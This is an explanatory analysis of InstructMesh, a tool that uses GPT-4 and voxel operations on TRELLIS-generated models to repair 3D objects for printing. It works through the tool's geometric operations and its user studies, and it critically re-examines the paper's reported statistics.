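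If the user paints one patch on the arm of the glasses and another on the frame, the hull is a straight bar between them. Painting all around the rim of a mug makes the hull a disc, so fill can also make a lid. Fill works badly on curved parts that are supposed to enclose a space. If the user paints the whole inside of the dragon-shaped handle, the hull includes the gap for the fingers, and fill closes it.

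Trim removes voxels close to the painted surface, such as a stray lump on a vase:

V′ = V \ { p : |d(p, S)| ≤ τ }

In this formula, d is the signed distance to the surface, negative inside the material and positive outside it, and τ is the threshold. This version removes voxels on both sides of the surface. The official version may treat the two sides differently, which would explain why it uses a signed distance.

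Erode works inwards. It removes a shell of voxels to thin a surface, hollow out a part or carve a channel:

V′ = V \ { p beneath S : depth(p) < e }

Depth is the number of layers below the painted surface. The layer containing that surface has depth 0, so e = 1 removes only that layer.

Flatten prepares a surface that has to sit flat, like the base of a mug that rocks on the table. It fits a plane to the painted region and removes what sticks out beyond it:

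V′ = V \ { p near S : (p − c) · n > 0 }

The plane passes through c, the average position of the painted points. Its normal n points outwards along the direction in which those points vary least. Dents on the other side of the plane remain, because removing voxels can't fill them.

TRELLIS's grid records only the surface of an object, which is a problem for the subtractive operations. When a lump grows out of a vase, the surface runs over the lump, and there may be no voxels underneath where the wall should continue, so removing the lump's voxels could leave a hole. Flattening a bump under a mug could do the same, unless flatten also leaves a layer of voxels in the plane. After a repair like this, it makes sense to check for holes and close any with fill.

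The surface-only grid may make it easier to create channels. A leg of the octopus dispenser that looks solid on screen can be an empty tube in the grid, closed at both ends. Opening the ends may be enough to make a tunnel, if the decoder treats the empty voxels inside as air.

The settings h, r, τ and e come from the twelve presets. To tune them, the team took a fifth of its survey data, painted the flaws by hand and tried ranges of settings on each kind of flaw. One operation often needed different settings for different flaws, so there are twice as many presets as operations. Users can also apply operations one after another. For example, the team bridges disconnected parts by filling the gap and then eroding the result to a suitable thickness.

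### Opening the dragon mug

In the team's own example, the instruction that a mug's sealed lid should be open corresponds to erode. Suppose the mug is 100 millimetres tall and its lid is a flat disc 80 millimetres across. Each voxel is 100 / 64 = 1.5625 millimetres along each side, so the lid has a radius of 40 / 1.5625 = 25.6 voxels. The number of voxels in one layer is about

N = π × 25.6² ≈ 2,060

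Removing the lid therefore means changing about 2,060 grid entries from occupied to empty, less than 1 percent of the total. Roughly 160 of these voxels form the outer ring, where the lid meets the wall. They belong to both, so removing them shortens the mug by 1.6 millimetres. This hardly matters, but a user who wants to keep the full height can stop painting just inside the edge.

A thick lid with a hollow beneath it needs a deeper edit. If the lid is 5 millimetres thick, its upper surface is in layer 63 and its lower surface in layer 60. Erode with e = 1 would remove only the upper surface, and the lower one would still seal the mug. Removing both takes e = 4. Staying inside the edge is more important at that depth, because removing four layers of the wall as well would take 6 millimetres off the mug.

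Once the mug is open, its wall may be only one voxel thick. The user can now see inside, paint the inner surface and apply expand with r = 1, which adds one layer on the inside and makes the wall about 3.1 millimetres thick. The layer beyond the outer surface is out of range, so expand doesn't cover the dragon's relief. Thickening the whole wall adds about 9,400 voxels, more than four times as many as the lid had.

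### Rebuilding the mesh

Those 9,400 new voxels need feature vectors as well as positions, and TRELLIS's second stage normally produces these vectors. The InstructMesh team writes that the decoder combines the edited voxels with learned appearance features. This description does not specify where the new voxels' features come from or whether the second stage runs again.

If the only edit were removing the lid, InstructMesh could skip the second stage. It could delete the lid's voxels and decode the rest, which already have saved features. But the features at the rim would still describe a surface that turns inwards to meet a lid. The decoder was trained on voxels with matching features, so it might not produce a clean rim from mismatched ones.

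Assigning features to new voxels is harder. Copying them from the nearest old voxel would be quick, but a feature vector from the top of a part may describe an upward-facing surface, which would be wrong on the part's side. Running the second stage again would give every voxel features that fit the new shape, but it would also replace the dragon's features, which the user wanted to keep.

There is a way to get suitable features for the new part without giving up the old ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VoxHammer*, edit TRELLIS models by running the generator again and, at every step, overwriting the features of the voxels that should stay the same:

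z ← M z_new + (1 − M) z_saved

M is 1 inside the edited region and 0 outside it, so only the region gets new features. Near the border, M can fall gradually from 1 to 0 to avoid a visible seam. To edit a model from elsewhere, VoxHammer first has to recover the saved values for each step by running TRELLIS backwards from the finished object to noise. InstructMesh generates its own models, so it could record these values during generation.

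The reported times don't establish which method InstructMesh uses. Generating a model takes an average of 31.7 seconds, or 43.7 seconds with an edit. The second figure probably covers the original generation plus one edit, so the edit itself would take about 12 seconds. That is plenty of time to change some voxels and decode them. It might also be enough to run the second stage again, depending on how the 31.7 seconds are divided between the stages.

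The other possible reading is that each edit takes 43.7 seconds. An edit would then take longer than generating a new model, which would suggest that most of the generator runs again. A mug that needs three repairs would take about 68 seconds of computing time on the first reading and 163 on the second, not counting the time the user spends painting, giving instructions and checking previews.

### What happens to the rest of the object

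The team describes its edits as localized but reports no measurement of how much the rest of the object changes. Voxels outside the reach of the operation stay exactly where they were, so removing the lid can't delete one of the dragon's wings or move its head. Colours and fine surface details are less certain to stay the same, because they depend on the features and the decoder.

Rerunning the second stage can alter details anywhere on the mug, because it starts from random numbers and its network compares every part of the object with every other part. Most of the changes would probably be to the colours. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested TRELLIS's own method of keeping the voxels and rerunning the second stage with a new prompt, and found that it mainly changed the texture and had a negligible effect on the shape. With the original prompt, the texture should change less. Someone who prints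 in a single colour might not notice any difference.

If only the decoder runs, the missing lid could still affect the rest of the mug, though less. Xiang and colleagues describe a decoder that divides the grid into windows of 8 by 8 by 8 voxels, and information passes between the voxels within each window. Every other layer shifts the windows by four voxels, so a change can affect voxels about four further away with each layer. With twelve such layers, the missing lid could in principle affect the surface more than 40 voxels away, or nearly 70 millimetres down the mug. The effect presumably fades well before that, and it is useful close to the rim, where the surface has to take a new shape.

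Tests of other editors show that TRELLIS doesn't automatically preserve what lies outside the edited region. Li and colleagues built a test set of 100 models with three edits each and marked the region each edit was allowed to change. They then compared everything outside that region before and after the edit. TRELLIS's own method, which regenerates the contents of a region, produced about four times as much geometric error as VoxHammer.

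The difference in appearance was larger. Li and colleagues measured it with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely two images match:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels, on a scale where full brightness is 1. TRELLIS's method scored 23.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel difference of about 6.6 percent of full brightness and would often be visible. VoxHammer scored 41.7 decibels, a typical difference of about 0.8 percent, which would not.

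VoxHammer also reuses stored data from the network's attention layers, where different parts of the object influence one another. Without this data, its score fell to 35.7, even though it still overwrote the features of the unedited voxels. Holding those features fixed therefore helps a great deal to preserve an object, but doesn't fully preserve it.

These figures don't test InstructMesh itself. TRELLIS's own method generates new voxels as well as new features, whereas InstructMesh changes voxels by rule. Li and colleagues were also testing their own system, VoxHammer. According to *Beyond Prompts*, VoxHammer failed on 67 percent of the samples from a dataset called DT4D because errors built up when it ran the generator backwards.

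*EditFlow3D* (2026) compares several editors that use TRELLIS and reports that some changed the appearance of the whole object or left breaks in the surface near the edge of the edit. This suggests checking the rim and the dragon's colours when InstructMesh shows the old and new mugs next to each other. *Vinedresser3D* (2026) describes an editor that automatically detects the region to change. With this step switched off, the editor sometimes altered parts that it should have left alone, which supports asking the user to mark a region, even roughly.

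The team could fairly easily measure how well the tool preserves the rest of the model, because they have the old and new meshes for every repair in their tests. They could leave out the painted region and its surroundings and calculate how far the remaining surface moved.

### How fine an edit can be

InstructMesh can't add or remove less than one voxel, and a voxel's size depends on the size of the print. The table assumes that the object's height is its longest dimension and fills the grid.

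| Height of the object | One voxel | One decoder cell | One voxel compared with a 0.8 mm wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 1.56 mm | 0.39 mm | 2.0 times as thick |
| 150 mm | 2.34 mm | 0.59 mm | 2.9 times as thick |
| 200 mm | 3.13 mm | 0.78 mm | 3.9 times as thick |

A typical home printer makes a 0.8-millimetre wall from two lines of plastic, which is a common minimum for a wall that has to hold together. A layer one voxel thick is well above that at all three sizes, so the limit rarely makes an added wall too thin to print. The decoder can place the surface anywhere within a voxel, so the final wall may be somewhat thinner or thicker than the table shows.

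The grid is more of a problem when a part needs a precise size. On a knee brace 200 millimetres tall, the width of a strap slot can change only in steps of about 3 millimetres. A strap 4 millimetres thick won't fit through a slot one voxel wide and has more than 2 millimetres of play in a slot two voxels wide. That is probably acceptable for a strap but not for a battery cover or a screw hole. For those, the user would have to adjust the mesh in another program after the last InstructMesh edit.

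*3DMorph* has the same limit because it uses the same kind of grid. Its developers attribute some of their failures to voxel and feature resolution that was too low for details such as a truck's wheels.

The InstructMesh team expects better generators to allow smaller repairs. TRELLIS.2 would help only a little, because even its finest grid has voxels about 1 millimetre wide on the 100-millimetre mug.

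The grid also limits how large an object can get. The mug already spans the grid's full height, so extrude can't make it taller unless InstructMesh first shrinks it within the grid. Each voxel would then cover more of the mug, making later edits coarser.

### Why voxels are easier to edit than triangles

In a watertight mesh, every edge belongs to exactly two triangles. Deleting the mug's lid breaks this rule all around the rim, where each edge now belongs to only one. Any new surfaces have to give each of these edges a second triangle, with corner points that match those of the rim and colours that fit the old triangles.

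Modelling programs can automate much of this by subtracting one solid from another, such as a cylinder from the mug. But the result is only reliable if both meshes are closed. Tessl's *mesh processing*, a copy of the documentation for one of the mesh libraries that InstructMesh uses, lists an option to check that they are closed before subtracting. Generated meshes don't always pass this check, since about a tenth of the models in the team's survey had gaps, tears or ambiguous surfaces.

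Any combination of occupied and empty voxels is a valid grid, because a voxel grid has no edges or corner points to match. The decoder works out the triangles and colours afterwards, so a rule as short as "remove everything within this distance" can work as a complete editing operation. Editing voxels is less precise than editing triangles, which lets someone place the rim of a mug to a hundredth of a millimetre.

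Someone who knows the software can edit a mesh quickly. In *Blender for 3D Printing*, a guide for the printer maker Prusa, Kohout (2026) writes that colleagues are surprised to get an edited model back within minutes. They would like to learn Blender too, but they find it intimidating compared with a slicer. InstructMesh spares them from having to learn it, but it is less clear that it would save Kohout any time.

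### Fixed rules or a trained editor

The team used geometric rules to change the voxels instead of training a model to do it directly from a written instruction. They give three reasons: a rule has a clear meaning that the interface can preview and explain, simple rules can be combined into more complex repairs, and rules need no training data. There are no large collections of 3D models before and after repair for printing to train on.

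The lack of data is becoming a weaker reason. Li and colleagues agree that pairs of models before and after a local edit are very hard to collect, but other researchers now generate them. For *Feedforward 3D Editing via Text-Steerable Image-to-3D*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that produces training data automatically, then used the data to train an editor that follows written instructions. The same approach might work for repairs. Researchers could seal the tops of working mug models and train an editor to reopen them, although these artificial flaws might not resemble the ones that TRELLIS makes.

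Training doesn't have to take much compute either. *Towards Scalable and Consistent 3D Editing* (2025) describes an editor that leaves TRELLIS unchanged and tunes 252 million additional parameters. Its training took 40,000 steps of 16 examples each, or 640,000 examples counting repeats. The largest TRELLIS model took 400,000 steps of 256 examples each, or 160 times as many examples.

The better argument for rules is that they are predictable. Erode removes one layer under the paint every time, so a novice can learn what to expect. A trained editor told to open the mug might also slim the handle or change the dragon's pose, because its training examples allowed such changes. The user would then have to inspect the whole object after every edit.

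InstructMesh is only partly predictable because its decoder, a trained network, determines the final surface. The rules determine only the voxels, so the preview can show exactly which voxels the edit will remove but not whether the rim will be smooth.

Rules also do not distinguish between the parts of an object. Erode treats a claw resting on the lid the same way as the lid, since both are voxels within its range. A trained editor might recognise that the claw belongs to the dragon and leave it in place. It might also handle repairs that are awkward to build from six operations, such as turning a crude spout into one that pours well.

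Trained models can be combined with geometric operations. *Learning to Build Shapes by Extrusion* (2026) describes a language model trained to build meshes as a series of extrusions. The model generates the extrusions and a geometric rule carries them out, so the mesh's faces always connect correctly. The model can also add features to an existing mesh in a region the user specifies. The InstructMesh team suggests a similar design for future versions, in which a trained model would propose edits and geometric operations would carry them out.

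## Giving the instruction in words or with sliders

After painting the lid of the dragon mug to mark where the edit goes, the user specifies the change. They can type an instruction, which GPT-4 turns into one of the six operations, or pick an operation directly and adjust it with sliders. Both methods lead to the same preview.

### From a sentence to an operation

For written instructions, Faruqi and colleagues use in-context learning. Each time a user types an instruction, the program sends GPT-4 a prompt containing worked examples followed by the instruction. Each example pairs a description of a flaw with the operation that fixes it, and together they cover all six operations. GPT-4 follows the pattern in the examples without any change to its parameters, whereas fine-tuning would adjust them through further training. To add a seventh operation, the team would only have to program it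 and add examples of it to the prompt.

One of the team's own instructions is "the mug has a sealed lid that should be open". GPT-4 returns erode, along with settings from the fixed list, and the program applies erode to the voxels near the paint. In symbols:

(o, θ) = LLM(E, q)

V′ = o(V, S, θ)

E is the set of examples, q is the instruction, o is the operation and θ is its settings. As before, V is the old voxels, S is the painted surface and V′ is the new voxels. V and S appear only in the second line because GPT-4 never receives the shape. If the user paints the handle by mistake and types the same sentence, GPT-4 will still return erode, and the program will thin the handle.

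The settings are also harder to choose without the shape. A thick lid needs a deeper edit than a thin one, but the user might type the same sentence for both. The program could measure the lid's thickness in the voxel grid and add the number to the prompt as text. An instruction in millimetres, such as "Make the wall 3 millimetres thick", can't be converted to voxels until the user decides how large to print the mug.

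The fixed list limits how badly GPT-4 can go wrong. It can choose the wrong operation, but it can't make any other kind of edit or change voxels far from the paint. The list also rules out some clear requests. For example, none of the six operations can move the handle to the other side of the mug.

### How often GPT-4 chooses the right operation

GPT-4 chose the correct operation for 92.1 percent of the test descriptions, which came from the team's survey of generated models. The team used a random fifth of the data for the prompt's examples and for tuning the operations, and tested on the rest.

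Faruqi and colleagues don't report how many descriptions they tested. The survey's percentages imply about 270 flaws in total, so there were probably a little over 200 test descriptions, of which GPT-4 got 16 or 17 wrong. That gives a 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy of about 88 to 95 percent. Random guessing among six operations would be right about 17 percent of the time.

The score may overstate how well GPT-4 interprets novices' instructions. The survey's two expert annotators wrote both the test descriptions and the examples in the prompt, so GPT-4 had samples of their wording. A novice might just type "fix the top". Novices typed instructions in the team's user studies, but the team doesn't report how often GPT-4 interpreted them correctly.

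The score also measures only the choice of operation, so the right operation with the wrong depth counts as correct. Some of the mistakes may have been harmless, though, because trim and erode both remove material, and either might open a mug with a thin lid.

A wrong choice is usually easy to fix because the user sees a preview first. Suppose GPT-4 chooses fill for the sealed mug. The preview shows green where the user expected red, so the user cancels and rewords the instruction or switches to the sliders. This takes a few seconds and no regeneration. A mix-up between trim and erode is harder to spot because both appear in red. If the user confirms a wrong edit, regeneration takes less than a minute, and the undo function then restores the old model.

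Mistakes add up over several repairs. If they are independent, the chance that GPT-4 chooses correctly three times in a row is 0.921³, or about 78 percent.

### Sliders and presets

With sliders, the user picks an operation, such as expand, and sets how far it should go, without involving GPT-4. Someone who knows that a mug's lid is thick can increase the depth directly instead of relying on GPT-4 to infer it. But the user has to know which operation to pick, which may be hard for a novice because removing the lid takes "erode", and they might look for "cut" or "open" first.

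Both routes use the same twelve presets, which Faruqi and colleagues tuned by hand on the same fifth of the data that supplied GPT-4's examples. They chose twelve as a compromise, because more presets would have fitted more flaws but also cluttered the interface and given GPT-4 more options to mix up.

A fifth of 270 flaws is 54, or between four and five for each of the twelve presets, which is a small amount of data. The survey found only about 11 truncated features, so the tuning data probably included about two. A preset that extends those two parts by the right amount may leave the lip of a phone stand too short. The user can increase the length with the sliders, but with a written instruction they have to apply the same edit twice or find words that lead GPT-4 to a different preset, if there is one.

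### What the preview shows

The preview is the difference between two sets of voxels, with additions in green and removals in red:

green = V′ \ V

red = V \ V′

The program already has V and computes V′ from the operation's rule, so it can draw the difference between them without running the decoder. For the mug with a thin lid, it draws a red disc.

Faruqi and colleagues compare this to "what you see is what you get" software, such as a word processor that displays a page as it will print. The comparison holds for the voxels but not for the final surface and colours, which the decoder produces only after the user confirms.

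The red highlighting also shows only what will change. If the lid is thick and erode removes just the top layer, the red disc will look correct, but the underside of the lid will still seal the mug, and the user will find out only after regeneration. Edits inside an object, such as a channel through one of the octopus dispenser's legs, may also be hard to check because the outer surface can hide the red voxels.

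The team acknowledges that red and green are a poor pair of colours for some users. About one in twelve men of northern European descent and one in 200 women have trouble telling them apart. This matters less with the sliders, because someone who has just picked expand knows that it adds material. After a written instruction, the colour may be the user's main clue to which operation GPT-4 chose. Faruqi and colleagues suggest patterns or shapes as an alternative. Blue and orange would also work for most colour-blind people, as would a line of text naming the operation. Text would also help other users, since a red overlay is hard to see on a red model.

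### The second user study

The team's first user study tested whether novices could find and repair flaws. The second compared written instructions with sliders. For this study, the team recruited 12 new participants, seven women and five men, and paid them $20 each. None had experience with 3D modelling or CAD.

Each participant did 12 editing tasks, six with written instructions and six with sliders, using the same flawed models as the first study. The team counterbalanced which mode came first so that practice would not favour either. For each task, participants saw the flawed model next to a corrected version and had to make the same correction. Both modes showed a preview before every edit.

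After each block of six tasks, participants rated the mode they had just used by answering questions on scales from 1 to 7. The team adapted these questions from standard questionnaires such as the System Usability Scale. At the end, participants compared the two modes and said whether they preferred written instructions, sliders or a combination.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Written | Sliders | Difference, summed over 12 people |
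|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.67 | 3.25 | 7 points |
| Perceived accuracy | 5.00 | 5.17 | 2 points |
| Sense of control | 5.58 | 5.58 | None |
| Preview clearly showed what would happen | 6.67 | 6.75 | 1 point |
| Preview helped in deciding whether to accept | 7.00 | 6.75 | 3 points |

Six participants preferred written instructions and six preferred sliders, but all 12 wanted an interface that combines them. One who preferred the sliders disliked "waiting to see if my intent was clearly understood by the LLM". Another found it easier to describe the change in words. A third thought language was better for "making big fundamental changes". In InstructMesh, however, written instructions can't make more fundamental changes than the sliders can, because both lead to the same six operations.

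### How much the ratings can support

Faruqi and colleagues conclude that written instructions lower the barrier to entry and that sliders give a stronger sense of precision. The evidence that sliders feel more precise is very thin. Their ratings for perceived accuracy total only two points more across the whole group, a difference that could come from a single participant. The ratings for control are equal in the paper's text but higher for sliders in a figure caption.

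The paper reports no significance tests for this study, but the published averages and standard deviations allow a partial check. For two ratings from the same people, the usual test statistic is

t = d √n / s_d, where s_d² = s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂

Here d is the average difference, n is the number of people, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two ratings, and r is the correlation between them. With 12 people, t has to exceed about 2.2 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

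For effort, d is 0.58 and the standard deviations are 1.23 and 1.36. The result is significant only if r is above about 0.75, meaning that people who found one mode tiring generally found the other tiring too. That is possible, but the paper doesn't report the correlation. For accuracy, no set of whole-number ratings could reach the threshold. Even in the most favourable case, where two people rated the sliders one point higher and the other ten rated both modes the same, t is only about 1.5.

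The even split in preference is also uncertain. Six of the 12 participants preferred the sliders, which is compatible with a preference rate of about 21 to 79 percent among novices, so one mode could still be clearly more popular.

All of these figures are opinions. The team doesn't report how long the tasks took in each mode, how many attempts they needed or how many succeeded, so we can't tell from the paper whether the sliders are faster or more accurate. Participants may also have seen few of GPT-4's mistakes. If it was right 92.1 percent of the time, about 61 percent of participants would have completed six single-instruction tasks without a wrong operation.

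Showing participants the corrected model made the comparison fairer, because everyone was aiming for the same result. It also made the tasks easier than real repairs, where users have to imagine the finished object. Participants could describe the difference between two pictures and check the preview against the corrected model.

The previews got the highest ratings in the study, and participants probably found them useful. But the study can't show how much difference the previews made, because every participant had one for every edit. The paper still lists as a contribution a demonstration that combined workflows with previews "improve usability and transparency". To support that claim, the researchers would need a group without previews, and could then compare how many unwanted edits each group confirmed.

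The phrase "combined workflows" in the same sentence is also a problem, because no block of the study let participants use both modes. They only said they would like to have both. The finished tool does offer both, which seems sensible when preferences differ. But the study doesn't show whether people do better with two modes or lose time deciding between them, or which combination works best. For example, GPT-4 could choose the preset from a sentence, and the user could then adjust it with a slider, since GPT-4 has no information about the lid's thickness.

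### Replacing GPT-4

InstructMesh relies on GPT-4, a 2023 model, to handle written instructions, so anyone who rebuilds the tool now will probably need a different model. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reports that OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 in its API, the service through which other programs use its models, on 23 October 2026, ten days before the conference where the team presented InstructMesh. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists gpt-4-0613, a version from June 2023, and gpt-4-turbo among the models due to close. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Faruqi and colleagues don't say which version of GPT-4 they used, so it isn't clear whether their own server stopped handling written instructions that day.

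The InstructMesh team tested only GPT-4 but expects any modern LLM to work in its place. This is very likely true, because choosing one of six operations from a short description is an easy task for current models, and the examples in the prompt would work with any of them. Some errors might remain, however. If a description fits both trim and erode, even a better model can't determine which one the annotators had in mind. The team could check by running the same test descriptions through a newer model, which would take little time or money.

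Developers can now restrict a model's output to a set format, which would ensure that it always picks one of the twelve presets. Current models are also better at detecting ambiguous requests, so the tool could let the user choose between removing the whole lid and just cutting a hole to drink through.

Faruqi told Shipps that language models are "great at text and images", but InstructMesh gives GPT-4 only text. Later versions of GPT-4 could take images, and current models interpret them much better. Given a picture of the painted mug, a model might detect that the paint is on the handle when the instruction is about the lid. A picture of the outside still wouldn't show how thick the lid is, so the program would have to supply the thickness from the voxel grid.

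In a bigger change, some language models can now build 3D shapes themselves. 量子位's *GPT-6要“吃掉”3D公司？* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra building a hospital corridor in Blender from written prompts alone. Such a model could presumably also cut an opening in a mug, without a fixed list of operations. GPT-6 Astra had more trouble with detailed figures. When the outlet gave it and the 3D generator Meshy the same picture of a blond swordsman, Meshy produced separate strands of hair and the leaf pattern on his shield. GPT-6 Astra's swordsman had hair like a helmet and a body that looked assembled from simple blocks. For the dragon mug, this suggests using a 3D generator for the dragon even if a language model can open the lid.

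## How well the repairs work, in tests and in print

Faruqi and colleagues made the repairs themselves in a first test, then had 12 novices try in a second. In both tests, an independent reviewer judged the digital models, not prints. The team separately printed six objects, including the dragon mug.

### Repairs by the researchers

For the technical evaluation, the researchers tested the tool on the flaws from their survey of generated models. They repaired each flaw separately, even when a model had several. They painted the flaw, applied one of the tool's operations and saved the result. The reviewer then marked the repair as successful or unsuccessful.

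Repairs of missing openings, such as the mug's sealed lid, succeeded 96.3 percent of the time, and repairs of wall thickness issues succeeded 95.65 percent of the time. The lowest rate was 83.33 percent, for fused or duplicated features, such as a second handle pressed against the first. These may be harder to repair because the user has to separate two parts that share voxels, whereas opening a lid only requires removing material.

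The people who made these repairs had designed the operations, so they knew which one to choose and where to paint. Their success rates are closer to the tool's best than to what a newcomer could expect. They don't report how many attempts they allowed themselves per flaw. Only one person reviewed the results, so it's unclear how much the verdicts depend on that person's idea of a successful repair.

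The team says it tested on four-fifths of its data and kept the other fifth for tuning the presets, but the published rates don't fit that split well. The rate for wall thickness issues is 95.65 percent, or 22 out of 23, and among plausible totals only multiples of 23 give that figure. The full survey found 23 models with these issues, so four-fifths of them would be about 18. The other two rates also match the full survey, as 52 of 54 missing openings and 25 of 30 fused or duplicated features.

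The test may therefore have included the flaws the team used to tune the presets, which would inflate the rates somewhat. Alternatively, some models may have had several wall thickness flaws each, and the test portion may have contained 23 by chance.

The samples are small. If the lowest rate comes from 25 successes in 30, its 95 percent confidence interval is about 66 to 93 percent. For 52 successes in 54, the interval is about 87 to 99 percent. The intervals overlap, so fused features may not be harder to repair than missing openings.

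Testing each flaw separately also doesn't measure how often a whole model ends up usable. If each repair works 90 percent of the time and the repairs are independent, a model with three flaws has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of being fully repaired. A later edit could spoil an earlier one, because each edit produces a new mesh.

### The first user study

The novices repaired whole models. The team recruited 12 students from non-technical subjects, seven men and five women aged 20 to 39, with no experience of 3D modelling, CAD or digital fabrication. Each worked on five models drawn at random from the team's survey, with one to four annotated flaws per model.

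Participants first looked over a model and named its flaws, thinking aloud. They then used InstructMesh to repair the flaws in any order, with up to 10 minutes per model, and judged whether each repair had worked. After the sessions, an independent expert in 3D modelling and fabrication judged the same repairs by whether they had restored the object's function.

The five models had 13 flaws in total, so the 12 participants had 156 chances to find and repair one. They spotted the flaw in 141 cases (90.4 percent) and repaired it in 140 (89.7 percent). The success rate was above 80 percent for every type of flaw, similar to the researchers' own results. Novices may therefore not need much skill to get most of the tool's benefit, although these five models could also have been easier than the others in the survey.

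Ease of spotting and ease of repair didn't go together:

| Type of flaw | How easy it was to spot | Average repair time, in minutes (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated features | Easier than topological errors | 3.00 (0.95) |
| Missing openings | Among the easiest | 2.33 (1.24) |
| Fused features | Easier than topological errors | 1.84 (0.75) |
| Topological errors | Hardest | 1.50 (0.52) |

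Extraneous artifacts were also among the easiest to spot. Truncated features may have taken longest because the user has to judge how far to extend a part. Repair times also include processing, which takes about 12 or 44 seconds per edit, depending on how one reads the team's timings. The longer figure is almost half the average time to repair a topological error.

Faruqi and colleagues conclude that novices can find and repair visible flaws in under ten minutes per model, though ten minutes was also the time limit. Repairing four missing openings at 2.33 minutes each would take more than nine minutes, so some of the failures may be repairs that participants ran out of time to finish. The team doesn't report how often that happened.

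The differences between types of flaw are based on very few examples. The statistics imply that the five models had six types of flaw, with about two examples of each. If one truncated part was awkward to reach with the brush, that alone could explain the three-minute average. The results list five of the six types, and these don't include hollowing errors, wall thickness issues or missing bridges. The study therefore included at most one of those three, although they are the flaws most likely to make a print weak.

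Participants liked the tool, and one said, "I don't feel the need to learn CAD software". None of them had used CAD, though, so they couldn't compare the two.

### What happened to the flaws that participants missed

NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ научили исправлять ошибки в трехмерных моделях до их изготовления* (2026), a Russian-language news report, states that untrained users found and fixed about 90 percent of the problems. This merges separate figures for spotting flaws and repairing them, both of which someone working alone has to do.

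Participants missed 15 flaws, and 16 repairs failed, but these appear to be mostly different flaws. In 11 of the 16 failures, the participant believed that the repair had worked, so they had presumably noticed the flaw. Only the other five failures could involve flaws that the participant never saw, so at least ten of the 15 missed flaws must have been noticed later and repaired.

The paper doesn't say whether participants noticed these flaws as they worked or the researchers pointed them out before the repairs began. If the researchers pointed them out, the 89.7 percent is the success rate of novices who had help finding the flaws.

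For a user without help, a reasonable estimate is

P(spotted and repaired) ≈ 0.904 × 0.897 ≈ 0.81

This assumes that the missed flaws were as easy to repair as the others. Without that assumption, participants may have both spotted and repaired from 125 to 140 of the 156 flaws, or 80 to 90 percent. Even 80 percent is a good result for people who had never edited a 3D model.

The 12 participants worked on 60 models in total. Even if each failed repair was on a different model, 44 of the 60 (73 percent) ended with every marked flaw repaired. The number is higher if any model had more than one failed repair.

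These figures cover only flaws the team's annotators had marked. Participants could also have reported flaws that weren't there and repaired parts that were fine. The team charts precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) for each model but doesn't discuss false alarms in the text. Participants also knew they were looking for flaws, while a user at home who is pleased with a model may not look for any.

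### Failed repairs that went unnoticed

The 11 failures that participants took for successes matter more to a home user than the other five, because a user who doesn't notice that a repair has failed will print the model instead of undoing the repair and trying again.

The participants and the expert agreed on 145 of 156 flaws, or 93 percent. Faruqi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of verdicts and conclude that they align closely. But the expert judged 140 of the repairs successful, so participants who called every repair a success would have agreed with the expert 90 percent of the time.

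Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.929 − 0.872) / (1 − 0.872) ≈ 0.45

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side's rating was "successful". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.45 is only moderate agreement.

In all 11 disagreements, the participant was more optimistic than the expert. If both were equally strict, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance of all 11 going the same way would be 2 × 0.5¹¹, or about 0.001. This calculation assumes the disagreements are independent, so it understates that chance if one person or one tricky flaw accounts for several of them. Still, the result suggests that participants tended to accept repairs too easily.

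The team's own test is hard to reconcile with these counts. The team reports F(1,587) = 0.40, where 587 is the error degrees of freedom, which depends on how many values were analyzed. Two verdicts on each of 156 flaws make 312 values, far too few to give 587. An ordinary one-way test on the published counts gives an F of about 6.3, which would be significant.

Users could catch some of these failures by checking the repaired model in the slicer's layer preview. The team could also ask its expert what was wrong in the 11 cases. If most involved lids that still had a layer underneath, for example, a simple warning might prevent similar failures.

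### Problems with the other statistical tests

Faruqi and colleagues say they used repeated-measures analysis of variance, which suits a study where the same people work on every model. The method compares the differences between models with the variation that remains after removing each person's general skill. With five models and 12 people, there are (5 − 1) × (12 − 1) = 44 error degrees of freedom.

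The paper reports F(4,55) for all three comparisons between models. That fits an ordinary one-way analysis, which treats the 60 results as if they came from 60 different people and leaves 60 − 5 = 55 degrees of freedom. Differences in skill then remain in the unexplained variation, which usually makes real effects harder to detect.

Two of the three comparisons were significant anyway. Flaws were easier to spot in the first model than in the fifth, and simpler models took less time to repair. Both results would probably remain significant under the correct analysis.

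The third claim, that novices repair simple and complex models about equally well, is less secure. The team found no significant effect of the 3D model on repair success, but the F value was 2.25 and the threshold for significance was about 2.5. In a repeated-measures analysis, the same data would show a significant effect if differences between people made up more than about 30 percent of the leftover variation, which is only modestly above the 20 percent or so expected by chance.

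The comparisons between types of flaw raise a similar puzzle. For spotting flaws, the paper reports F(5,139), which fits all 156 flaws if the analysis accounts for differences between the 12 people. For repair time and repair success, it reports F(5,121). The same type of analysis would then cover only 138 flaws, fewer than the 140 that participants successfully repaired. This discrepancy matters little, because the effect of flaw type on repair success was only just significant and the follow-up tests found no types that differed.

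These caveats make the comparisons between models and flaw types less trustworthy than the overall rates, but they don't change the counts of 141 flaws spotted and 140 repaired.

### The printer

The team printed its six objects on a Stratasys J55, an office machine for product designers that cost around $100,000 when it came out in 2020. It uses PolyJet, a process in which a print head deposits droplets of liquid resin and ultraviolet light hardens them. Most home printers cost a few hundred dollars and melt a plastic thread instead.

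Stratasys (2020) gives the J55's weight as 228 kilograms. Its platform rotates under a fixed print head, and it prints layers about 0.019 millimetres thick. Home printers commonly use 0.2-millimetre layers, so a mug 10 centimetres tall would have about 5,300 layers on the J55 and 500 on a home printer.

The J55 can also print in full colour, which is how a knee brace can come out looking like blue denim. It uses up to five resins at once, and a Stratasys brochure advertises more than 500,000 colour combinations. A home printer with one spool of plastic would print the same file in a single colour.

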